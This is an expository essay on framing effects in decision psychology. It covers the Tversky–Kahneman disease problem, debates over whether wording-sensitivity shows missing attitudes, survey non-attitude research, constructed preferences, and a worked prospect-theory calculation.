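# Framing effects and attitudes: does sensitivity to wording show a gist representation or no attitude at all?

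## What framing effects are and why they raise a question about attitudes

A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes in different words changes someone's choice or judgment. The best-known example is the disease problem, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it.

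One group of 152 students read a version with the outcomes worded as lives saved. The sure option would save 200 people, and the gamble offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The sure option was chosen by 72% of them. A separate group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths. The sure option meant that 400 people would die, and the gamble offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

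If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so the sure option is the same in both versions. The gamble is also the same in both, so the outcomes can't explain why most people chose the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a sure option and a gamble, with the outcomes of both worded as either gains or losses. In attribute framing, people judge a single item, and the wording describes one of its features positively or negatively. They tend to rate the item higher when the wording is positive, as when ground beef is labeled "75% lean" rather than "25% fat."

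Framing effects are most puzzling when the two descriptions are equivalent, or at least seem to be, but researchers also use the word "framing" for other effects. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, distinguishes two of these. In goal framing, a message stresses either the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it, and the effects are tiny. In emphasis framing, two messages draw attention to different sides of an issue, such as government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending. Emphasis framing accounted for about 60% of the framing papers in one count he cites, but it isn't odd for a person to change her mind after hearing a different consideration.

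### Description invariance and attitudes

Most theories of rational choice assume description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions of the same options should not change a choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman wrote that if a person would agree on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, she should choose the same way under both, even without reflecting. They thought the rule so basic that theorists build it into their notation and rarely state it as a testable assumption. For example, a model that represents an option as a list of outcomes and probabilities cannot record whether those outcomes were described as survivors or as deaths.

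In principle, people could obey the rule by translating every description into one standard form before choosing, such as the number of survivors. They do something like this in perception and language. A white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light, and listeners quickly forget whether a sentence was active or passive. But Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people don't automatically translate options this way.

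An attitude, as the term is used here, is a lasting mental state that is directed at something and helps explain what a person does. A belief is an attitude of taking something to be true, such as that the disease will kill 600 people. A preference is a comparative attitude, since to prefer A to B is to rank A as better than B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly take the things ranked to be states of the world. On that view, a preference between the two programmes is a preference between possible outcomes, and the words used to describe those outcomes are not part of it.

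Social scientists often use "attitude" more narrowly, to mean an evaluation. The textbook *Voter behaviour* defines an attitude as an evaluation that combines emotions, beliefs and knowledge about something, and an opinion as the expression of an attitude. The difference matters because experimenters observe only the expression.

### Random and systematic answers

People who have no view on a question may answer it anyway. If every student in the 1981 study had flipped a coin, about half of each group would have chosen the sure option, whatever the wording. The actual gap between the groups was 50 percentage points, almost nine times the standard error of the gap for coin-flippers in groups of that size.

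If people answered at random twice, some would switch from the sure option to the gamble, others would switch the opposite way, and over a large group the switches would cancel out. In a systematic shift, more people switch one way than the other, and an observer can predict which way before asking anyone. Tversky and Kahneman judged departures from the theory of rational choice "too systematic to be dismissed as random error", and they are plainly right about the disease problem.

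A predictable shift in answers rules out choosing at random, but it leaves open whether people had an attitude before they were asked. Someone with no view could take one from the wording, for instance by choosing the sure option when it sounds good and avoiding it when it sounds bad. If many people did this, their answers would also shift predictably.

### How reliable the effect is

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, counts the framing effect among the best-established findings in psychology. Kühberger estimates its size in the disease problem at about d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. He likens this to a success rate that rises from 36% to 64%. Two of his sources are especially convincing. The Many Labs Replication Project pooled the results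 from all its participating studies, including any that failed to find the effect, and found d = 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries gave nearly the same figure on a similar scale.

However, the 1981 gap was roughly twice as large as two other estimates. In an older meta-analysis that Kühberger cites, covering more than 40 studies with problems built like this one, 63% chose the sure option when the outcomes were gains and 41% when they were losses, a gap of 22 points. A 2022 project by DeKay and colleagues, which varied the subject matter, numbers, probabilities and layout, found a gap of about 26 points.

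Nobody in the 1981 study answered both versions, so its percentages give only a range for how many people would have changed their choice with the wording. If the two groups were alike, between 50% and 72% of people would have gone from the sure option to the gamble. With the more typical figures of 63% and 41%, the minimum drops to 22%. Kühberger remarks that about a quarter of participants show no effect, since about three-quarters made the expected choice in each version, but some of the students who took the sure option when they read about lives saved would presumably have taken it whichever version they read.

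McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe an experiment in which participants read both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. In the gain version, 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss version, and about 20% of participants showed the framing effect in their own two answers. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, and people who see both versions may try to look consistent, so 20% could well be too low for people in general. Still, the wording makes no visible difference to many people's answers, so an argument from framing effects to missing attitudes applies first to the people who switch.

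### The inference from framing to no attitude

That argument runs as follows.

1. Someone who has an attitude to an outcome responds alike to equivalent descriptions of it.
2. The survival wording and the death wording are equivalent descriptions of the same outcomes.
3. Many people respond differently to the two wordings.
4. So those people have no attitude to the outcomes.

The argument is valid, and it would also apply to a language model whose answers change with the wording. Experiments have shown that people respond differently to the different descriptions, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that having an attitude guarantees the same response to equivalent descriptions or that these descriptions are equivalent.

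Versions of this reasoning have been influential. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), started from the related finding that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. If preferences change with the way a question is asked, he wondered, "in what sense do they exist?" The political scientist Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, applied this reasoning to opinion polls. In American surveys from the mid-1980s, 20 to 25% of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63 to 65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Bartels concluded that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". By this he meant that they have real values and beliefs, which a question may or may not tap, but no definite ranking of policies.

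This is a weaker conclusion than the one in step 4. If preferences are one kind of attitude, Bartels denies that people have that kind but accepts that they have others. His example is also weaker than the disease problem, because "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may call different programmes to mind. He dismisses that worry, but it is harder to show that the two phrases cover the same things than to show that saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die.

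The argument's weakest premise looks to be that people who have an attitude will respond alike to equivalent descriptions. This may seem plausible partly because it resembles description invariance, but description invariance is a rule about how people ought to choose. A person can break a rule of arithmetic and still have beliefs about numbers, so it is unclear why breaking a rule about descriptions should show that she has no preferences. Tversky and Kahneman did not think it did. They wrote of people who "have a definite preference" and who might have a different one if they met the same problem in another form. They compared this to mountains whose relative heights seem to change as a traveller moves. The traveller has reason to distrust some of her impressions, but not to doubt that the mountains have heights. But Tversky and Kahneman also admitted that choice offers no objective standard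 like the true height of a mountain, and someone who doubts that the preference exists will rely on that difference.

A person can have an attitude and still show a framing effect if she is indifferent between the options. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average number of survivors has no reason to favour either, and the wording could determine her choice. McKenzie and colleagues grant this, but they distinguish indifference from having no preference at all. If the sure option saved 201 people instead of 200, an indifferent person would have to choose it, while someone with no settled ranking could remain undecided. Indifference seems unlikely to explain most people's switches, because the 2022 project by DeKay and colleagues included pairs of options with unequal averages, and the effect persisted across almost everything they varied.

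### Where the positions part ways

On one view, the argument is sound because people form a preference while they answer, using whatever the question presents. Differently worded questions therefore produce different preferences, and the direction of the shift comes from the wording, not from an earlier view.

Another view is that people do have attitudes, but toward gains and losses measured from a reference point, the level they treat as normal. The two wordings suggest different reference points. Kahneman held a version of this view late in life. In 2015 emails published in Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), he wrote of the disease problem that "Preference is gone", because the moral emotion attaches to changes and the final states are identical. He accepted that people have no preference between the final states, but still thought they have strong feelings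 about saving and losing lives.

Kahneman did not say this about every framing effect. In another of the 1981 problems, 88% of respondents who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way to the theatre said they would still buy a $10 ticket, but only 46% would buy a second ticket if they had lost the first. He recalled that people who saw both questions in a row tended to settle on buying, as if the lost-money version came closer to what they really wanted. In the disease problem, they were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer was truer. These observations were informal, as he acknowledged, but they suggest that the argument may hold for only some framing effects.

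Defenders of fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of memory and reasoning, argue that people with a stable attitude can still give different answers. In their view, people reduce each option to a gist representation, which captures its essential meaning, and apply their values to that. In the survival version, the choice becomes one between saving some people and either saving some or saving none, which favours the sure option. In the death version, it becomes one between some people dying and either some dying or none dying, which favours the gamble. On this account, people hold the same value in both versions, that saving lives is good and losing them is bad, and only the gist they apply it to changes.

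The last response is to deny that the descriptions are equivalent to the person reading them. Mandel and Kapler (2018) explain in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* that description invariance covers only descriptions that pick out the same events. Many readers take "200" to mean "at least 200". For them, the sure option could save more than 200 people in the survival version and let more than 400 die in the death version, so they face two different problems and may sensibly answer them differently.

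Kahneman came to think that decision-makers should judge for themselves whether two problems are the same. When asked, people have disagreed. In two experiments from 1993 that McKenzie and colleagues cite, Deborah Frisch asked people who had just shown the framing effect on the disease problem whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% of them said yes, and in the other 47% did. The rest saw no error in their own pair of answers. Some of them may have read the two versions as reporting different facts, but others may have accepted that the facts were identical and still thought there was more than one reasonable way to look at them.

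## The view that people have no attitude until they are asked

The people in Frisch's experiments who saw no error in their own answers may have had no view of the disease problem until someone asked. Nobody could have had an opinion about the two programmes beforehand, because Tversky and Kahneman made up the disease. The stronger claim, and the one worth arguing about, is that people also lack any earlier evaluation, for example of lives or risks, that would settle the choice once they understood it.

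Political scientists and psychologists have both concluded that many answers do not report an existing attitude. Political scientists asked the same people the same question several times and found that many answers changed as if at random. Psychologists asked about the same options in different ways and found that answers changed in a predictable direction, and only their findings resemble framing effects.

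### Answers that change at random

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Based on votes in Congress, he estimated that 18 in 20 members would have stayed on the same side over two years.

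People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had switched sides because their opinions drifted gradually, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because there was less time for opinions to change. Converse argued that only two simple mixtures of people could produce this pattern. One included people who deliberately switched sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsensical. The other was his "black and white" model, in which some people have perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answers at random each time. Random answers are unrelated to each other, so the time between interviews doesn't affect how well one predicts another.

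The model gives a rough estimate of how many people were guessing. If a share *s* of the public has a stable opinion and everyone else tosses a fair coin, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. For this to equal 13/20, *s* must be 0.3, so about 30% of people would have had a real opinion on a typical question. Another 35% would have repeated their answer by chance, so most of the people who gave the same answer twice would have been guessing.

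Converse also tested the model, as Smith (1981) explains in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate. Under the model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. Converse found almost exactly this for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds. But he had picked the housing and power question for his first test because it was abstract and seemed the most likely to fit, so it is a poor guide to how many people guess about more familiar issues.

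Several critics blamed the questions instead. They argued that people had stable attitudes but could not easily translate them into answers to vaguely worded questions, so someone near the middle might answer on either side. Converse countered with evidence that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question on it. If the wording were hopelessly vague, their answers should have wavered too. However, people who care about an issue may also hold views further from the middle, where vague wording matters less.

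Other evidence suggests that some people answer without having an opinion. Smith reports that when interviewers explicitly offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. He also describes a 1950s study in which 14% to 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion anyway.

Smith mainly objects that the idea of a "non-attitude" is vague. Converse's descriptions cover people who have no idea what a question refers to and people who understand it but do not care. They also seem to cover people who had never thought about an issue but understand the question and answer sincerely. This last group matters most for framing effects, since almost everyone who reads the disease problem belongs to it. Smith suggests a continuum between attitudes and non-attitudes, which seems more realistic than two sharply divided groups.

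### From guessing to following cues

Taken literally, the black and white model predicts no framing effect, because people with stable opinions give the same answer under either wording and everyone else answers at random, whatever the wording. To explain the disease problem, the model needs a further rule that makes people who are guessing favor the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other.

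One such rule is to follow whatever cues the question offers. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe an experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal before the US Congress. Some respondents answered a block of questions about inflation immediately before giving their opinion of the bill, and others answered unrelated questions first. After the unrelated questions, 12.5% favoured the bill, 25% opposed it, and the rest said they didn't know. After the inflation questions, 27.5% favoured it and 17.5% opposed it. Among people who gave an opinion, support was a third after the unrelated questions and about 61% after the inflation questions.

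Respondents seem to have taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue and a question that made clear what the issue was, the earlier questions no longer affected the answers. So people with no opinion of a bill can still answer in a predictable direction, but these respondents did have an attitude to something related. They presumably disliked inflation and so favored a bill they thought would reduce it.

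A cue could also work without any such attitude. Suppose each student who read the survival version of the disease problem in 1981 had tossed a coin weighted to pick the sure option 72% of the time, and the death version had changed the weight to 22%. The experiment would have produced the same results, although no student preferred either programme. To test for this, a researcher could give people the same version twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer. In the survival version, people with weighted coins would repeat their answer about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). A higher figure would mean that individuals differ in some lasting way that affects their choice. Tversky and Kahneman could not test for this because each student answered only once.

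Ambivalence could explain both the random changes and the predictable ones. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have reasons for both sides of most political issues, and answer based on whichever come to mind. What comes to mind depends partly on chance, so answers vary from one interview to the next, but it also depends on the questionnaire. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%.

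One of Zaller and Feldman's examples is a man who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Zaller and Feldman say that answers to survey questions mostly do not reflect "true attitudes". Yet this man clearly has attitudes to the rich and to people who cheat, but no overall verdict on the policy. This is close to Bartels's conclusion that citizens have real values but no definite ranking of policies, and it is a much weaker claim than saying that the man had nothing in his mind before the interview.

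### Preferences built while answering

Psychologists base their version of the view on predictable changes in the preferences people express. Tourangeau and Rasinski trace one form of it to Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who argued in 1980 that people do not always have well-formed opinions, and that when they don't, small differences in how a problem is posed can change the preferences they express. The central theme of Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *Behavioral Decision Research* (1992) is that people construct their judgments and choices. According to Bettman, Luce and Payne's *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), people can process only so much information, so they often have no well-defined preference and construct one using whatever strategy suits the task.

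Slovic illustrates the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are, but the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's calls. People have no "master list" of ranked options, at least when the options are complex or unfamiliar.

His best evidence is preference reversal, a mismatch between the gambles people choose and the prices they set. He and Lichtenstein tested for it in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each bet gains nine chips on average, and gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the one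 with the large prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the other.

Someone who cared only about the average gain would be indifferent between these bets and would have no reason to put a higher price on one of them. Slovic explains the reversal by compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to information in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both amounts of money, so the size of the prize matters more when people set a price than when they choose. He and his colleagues tested this by replacing the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's pass to the cinema. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as expected, but the remaining 24% must have some other cause.

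Another of Slovic's rules is that people give more weight to an option's most important feature when they choose between two options than when they adjust a number to make the two equally attractive. In one problem, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less for each life saved. Other respondents saw the same problem with one number missing, and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

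These rules can explain the direction of the framing effect, which pure guessing cannot. Weber and Johnson offer a similar account of attribute framing in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*. They suggest that the words "90% lean" and "10% fat" bring different things about ground beef to mind, and that people judge the beef by what they remember. In the same way, a reader of the disease problem might think first of people surviving or of people dying, depending on the wording, and build a preference from that.

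Once the psychologists have found a rule that predicts people's answers, they still need to explain why the rule is not itself an attitude, or at least the product of one. Slovic's answer is that different methods of asking produce different rankings, so no single ranking of the options could have existed beforehand. This is a strong argument against the idea that people read their answers off a complete list of preferences, but a weaker one against attitudes in general. A person who gives great weight to casualties when she chooses a safety programme must already think that casualties are bad, and a gambler who is impressed by 79 chips must already want chips. In both cases the rule determines how much an existing evaluation counts.

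People's answers are also more orderly than the word "constructed" may suggest. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a fixed sum of cash as a third option alongside the two bets, to check whether people's choices went in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Only 10% of the reversals involved such a circle. In the other 90%, people's choices were consistent with one another but conflicted with the prices they gave. Many people seem to have had a coherent ranking as long as the researchers kept to one way of asking.

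Weber and Johnson take a middle position, in which people retrieve past reactions that vary with the question, so they neither start from nothing each time nor have fixed preferences. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps to build what she measures. The comparison is a useful warning to researchers, but people must still construct their preferences from something already in their minds. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade go further and argue that answers constructed in this way express real attitudes, even if they are not preferences in the sense economists assume.

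### Do strong attitudes resist a change of wording?

If framing effects come from people who have no attitude, or only a weak one, people with strong attitudes should show smaller effects. Survey researchers had assumed this for decades but rarely checked it. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) tested it with 27 experiments in national telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. In each survey, a random half of the respondents heard one version of a question and the other half heard another. Everyone then said how strongly they felt about the issue, how important it was to them, or how certain they were.

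The experiments varied the order of questions or answers, the wording, and the form of the question, for instance by adding a middle option. Some experiments included two measures of attitude strength, which gave 31 tests. The change had a larger effect on people with weaker attitudes in 15 tests, as expected, and on people with stronger attitudes in 16. Pooled across the experiments, the effect was 0.4 percentage points larger for people with stronger attitudes, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

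Adding a middle option was the one exception. All three experiments that did this went the expected way, with an effect about 17 points larger among people with weaker attitudes. People with strong feelings seldom hold a view in the middle, which explains the difference. Only 12 of the other 28 tests went the expected way.

An experiment on free speech came closest to comparing equivalent descriptions. Interviewers asked half of the respondents whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Many more people said no to "allow" than yes to "forbid", although the two answers seem to mean the same thing. The gap was 17.0 points among people who were very certain of their view and 18.9 points among those who found the issue difficult. When Krosnick and Schuman repeated the experiment with a question about strength of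 feeling, the gap was 21.7 points among people with stronger feelings and nonexistent among the others. They were sceptical of this reversal because it differed so much from the first result. Even so, neither experiment supports the idea that only people without real opinions respond to wording.

#### The oil question and the choice of scale

The oil question looks more favourable to that idea. In late 1982, interviewers asked whether America's oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. People were more likely to choose whichever answer they heard last. Changing the order shifted the answers of very certain people by 8.9 points and those of less certain people by 18.3. When the survey was repeated in 1983, the shifts were 6.0 and 12.8 points. The effect was about twice as large among the less certain in both surveys, but Krosnick and Schuman found no significant difference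 between the groups.

They attributed this to their test's logarithmic scale, which compares odds, here the number of people who said the oil would run out divided by the number who said it would not. Among the very certain, the share who said it would run out rose from 7.8% to 16.7% when that answer came last, which multiplied the odds by 2.4. Among the less certain, the share rose from 28.7% to 47.0%, which multiplied the odds by 2.2. By this measure, the order had slightly more effect on the very certain.

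Krosnick and Schuman defended this logarithmic scale because percentages near zero or 100 have little room to change. If nearly everyone in a group agrees, few people are close enough to the line between agreeing and disagreeing for a small influence to change their answer. That is a fair point, but being far from the line may be part of what makes an attitude strong. Krosnick and Schuman themselves listed extremity as a reason to expect strong attitudes to resist a change of wording, and the scale partly removes that advantage before the comparison. Percentages seem the better measure of how many people a change of order sways.

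Even in percentages, however, the result is weak. The 1982 gap of 9.4 points between the groups has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in six. Certainty may well have reduced the effect of order a little on this question. But the order also clearly affected people who were very certain, which is hard to explain if it affects only people without an opinion.

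#### The abortion result

Krosnick and Schuman did find one striking result in the expected direction. Fewer people support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if interviewers have just asked about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. In August 1979 this order lowered support by 10.1 points among people who were very certain of their views on abortion and by 28.1 points among those who found the issue difficult. This time the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

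Three repeats of the experiment did not reproduce the 1979 result. The effects were 15.1, 7.6 and 25.0 points among respondents who were certain and 17.8, 12.1 and 22.0 points among the others. A similar experiment about trade with Japan found a somewhat larger effect among those who were certain. Krosnick and Schuman found nothing unusual about the 1979 survey and attributed its result to chance. With 31 tests, one or two results of that size would be expected even if attitude strength made no difference.

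#### Whether the measures were good enough

A single question about certainty or importance may be too crude to identify the people with real attitudes. Krosnick and Schuman replied that similar questions predict which attitudes last and which resist persuasion. They added that even a crude measure should have produced a weak trend in the right direction, and they found none.

People who think preferences are constructed have a better objection. The interviewers asked about strength after respondents had given their opinion, so a person who had just made up an answer could also have made up her certainty. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, avoided this problem in the first of three experiments by measuring strength three weeks before they varied the context of the questions. People with weak attitudes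 showed a significantly larger context effect on one of the two issues. The second experiment gave a similar result when the researchers measured how closely an attitude was connected to a person's other attitudes. In the third, strength made a difference when they combined several questions about different aspects of it, but not when they used a single question. Krosnick and Schuman used single questions, so they may have missed a real effect.

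Better measurement did not settle the matter, though. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, used several measures of attitude strength, including how quickly people answered and how extreme their views were. Neither a single measure nor a combination of them consistently predicted who would respond to changes in the questions. Different aspects of strength mattered for different effects. Lavine and colleagues had studied only the influence of surrounding questions, which may be one of the effects that strong attitudes do reduce. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that weak attitudes are the general explanation, but they may still matter in particular cases.

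Most of this research concerns survey questions, not gain-loss framing. Some of the wording changes also added information. For example, only one version of a question about gun permits mentioned the rights of gun owners. Krosnick and Schuman suspected that each kind of effect has its own causes. If so, we can learn little about the disease problem from results about the order of answers. Evidence on expertise and age is more directly relevant to gain-loss framing. Still, the survey experiments weaken the common inference that a person who is sensitive to wording had no real opinion.

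The more recent *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* reports 22 studies in which framing and other features of the context had less influence when people stated a value in money than when they made a choice. The proposed reason is that a question about money makes people think of what similar things cost, which gives them a standard from outside the question. A shopper who knows the usual price can therefore resist a frame without feeling strongly about the product. Readers of the disease problem make a choice about human lives and have no market price to use as a standard.

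## The view that people value gains and losses from a reference point

Readers of the disease problem have no market price to go by, but they may still compare each outcome with a reference point. Prospect theory explains how such comparisons could reverse their choice even if their values stay the same.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered prospect theory as a description of how people choose, not as advice. They argued against expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a value to each final state, such as her total wealth, and weights that value by the state's probability.

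In one of their experiments, 70 people imagined that they had received a bonus of 1,000 Israeli pounds, about a third of a typical family's monthly income. They then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the certain 500. A separate group of 68 imagined a bonus of 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Only 31% took the certain loss. Yet both groups faced the same final states, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Participants seem to have ignored the bonus, because it was common to both options, and judged only the changes after it.

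The larger bonus also made the second group richer, which might have made them more willing to take risks. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1986 with a similar problem in dollars, in which one group started $200 richer than the other. The preference reversed again, and further questions showed that a $200 difference in initial wealth had little or no effect by itself. The reversal depended on whether people saw the same final amounts as gains or as losses.

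### From editing to evaluation

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the first phase, editing, a person simplifies the options. She might combine two 25% chances of winning 200 into a single 50% chance, round a 49% chance of winning 101 to a 50% chance of winning 100, or drop whatever the options have in common. She also codes each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. The reference point is usually her current position, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that her expectations or how the options are described can shift it. For example, an employee who finds an unexpected tax deduction in her pay cheque experiences it as a loss, not as a smaller gain.

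In the second phase, she evaluates the edited options using two functions. The value function gives the subjective value of each gain or loss, and it has three main features:

- It is concave for gains, so each additional unit adds less value than the one before. The difference between winning 100 and 200 seems larger than the difference between winning 1,100 and 1,200. This favours a sure gain over a gamble with the same average.
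- It is convex for losses, so each additional unit hurts less than the one before. This favours gambling to avoid a sure loss.
- It is steeper for losses than for gains. This is loss aversion, and it explains why most people refuse an even bet to win or lose the same sum.

The weighting function determines how much each probability counts. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. They can do this even when they judge the probabilities correctly. A person can know that a coin is fair and still give the chance of heads a weight of less than one half when deciding whether to bet.

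Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave both functions a mathematical form. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

The exponent α controls the curvature, with 1 giving a straight line, and λ measures loss aversion. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

for gains. For losses it has the same form, with a separate parameter δ in place of γ.

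To estimate these numbers, they recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions, several days apart. A computer showed each student a gamble beside a list of guaranteed amounts, and the student's choices showed which amount was worth as much to them as the gamble. For the median student, a 5% chance of winning $100 was worth $14, a 50% chance was worth $36 and a 95% chance was worth $78. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202. The median estimates were 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

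### The disease problem worked through

Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022) explain in *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* that the word "saved" suggests a reference point of 600 deaths, while "die" suggests a reference point of no deaths. In the survival version, the sure option is therefore a gain of 200 lives, and the gamble is a one-in-three chance of gaining 600. In the death version, the sure option is a loss of 400 lives, and the gamble is a two-in-three chance of losing 600.

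The 1992 formulas then give the value of each option. Each gamble has only one outcome that differs from the reference point, so the gamble's value is that outcome's value multiplied by its weight.

| Version | Option | Value of the outcome | Weight | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Sure option | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1 | 106 |
| Survival | Gamble | 600^0.88 = 278.5 | w(1/3) = 0.336 | 94 |
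| Death | Sure option | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 1 | −439 |
| Death | Gamble | −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −626.5 | w(2/3) = 0.564 | −353 |

For the survival gamble, (1/3)^0.61 = 0.512 and (2/3)^0.61 = 0.781. Their sum, 1.293, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.523, so the weight is 0.512/1.523 = 0.336. For the death gamble, (2/3)^0.69 = 0.756 and (1/3)^0.69 = 0.469. Their sum, 1.225, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.341, so the weight is 0.756/1.341 = 0.564.

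A person with these functions chooses the sure option in the survival version, because 106 is more than 94, and the gamble in the death version, because −353 is less bad than −439. Most people's choices in 1981 suggested the same reversal.

In the survival version, the weight of 0.336 is almost exactly the true probability, so the preference for the sure option comes almost entirely from the curve of the value function. In the death version, the weighting also matters, because the weight is well below the true probability of 0.667 and the possible 600 deaths therefore count for less. If the person used true probabilities instead, the gamble would be worth −418, and she would still prefer it to the sure option, but by 21 units instead of 85.

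Loss aversion does not contribute to the reversal. It multiplies the values of both options in the death version by 2.25 and leaves those in the survival version unchanged, so it doesn't affect which option is better in either version. Someone who felt gains and losses equally strongly would make the same pair of choices, as long as her value function curved in opposite directions for gains and losses. Evidence for loss aversion is therefore not evidence for this explanation of the disease problem.

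The same functions can explain framing effects in choices where neither option is certain. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman describe, some people read how many of 100 patients would survive surgery or radiation therapy, and others read how many would die. All 100 patients would survive radiation treatment and 90 would survive surgery, but surgery had the better survival rate after five years. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths. If the value function has an exponent of 0.88, going from 90 survivors to 100 adds about 5 units of value. Going from 10 deaths to none adds about 8, even before accounting for loss aversion, because the change is closer to the reference point. The immediate advantage of radiation therefore seems larger when people read about deaths.

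The calculation's parameters come from 25 students' choices about money, so applying them to lives is an extrapolation. Kahneman and Tversky expected the main properties of the value function to carry over to lives, but not the exact numbers. The formulas also describe a typical person. Taken literally, they imply that everyone switches, but some students in each of the 1981 groups made the less popular choice. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that an S-shaped value function does not describe everyone.

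### An attitude to changes

In this explanation, the wording changes only the reference point, not the value function or the weighting function. The same final state, with 200 people alive and 400 dead, therefore has a value of 106 in one version and −439 in the other. These numbers represent a person's responses to a gain of 200 lives and a loss of 400, so neither can be the value she places on the final state itself.

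She may therefore have a real attitude towards changes. Kahneman and Tversky imagined a person's attitude to money as a book, with a page for each level of wealth and a value function on each page for changes from that level. Such an attitude could last for years and explain many choices, as attitudes are supposed to. If so, framing effects may show that people had no attitude to the final states in the disease problem, as Kahneman came to think, but not that they brought no attitudes to it at all.

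Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, compares valuing outcomes from a reference point to feeling temperature. Water at 20°C feels warm to a hand that has been in much colder water and cool to one that has been in much warmer water. The sense of temperature works the same way in both cases, by responding to the contrast. The comparison helps show how a stable disposition could produce opposite reactions to the same thing. However, the analogy is limited because the two groups of readers have only read different words, whereas the hands have been in different water.

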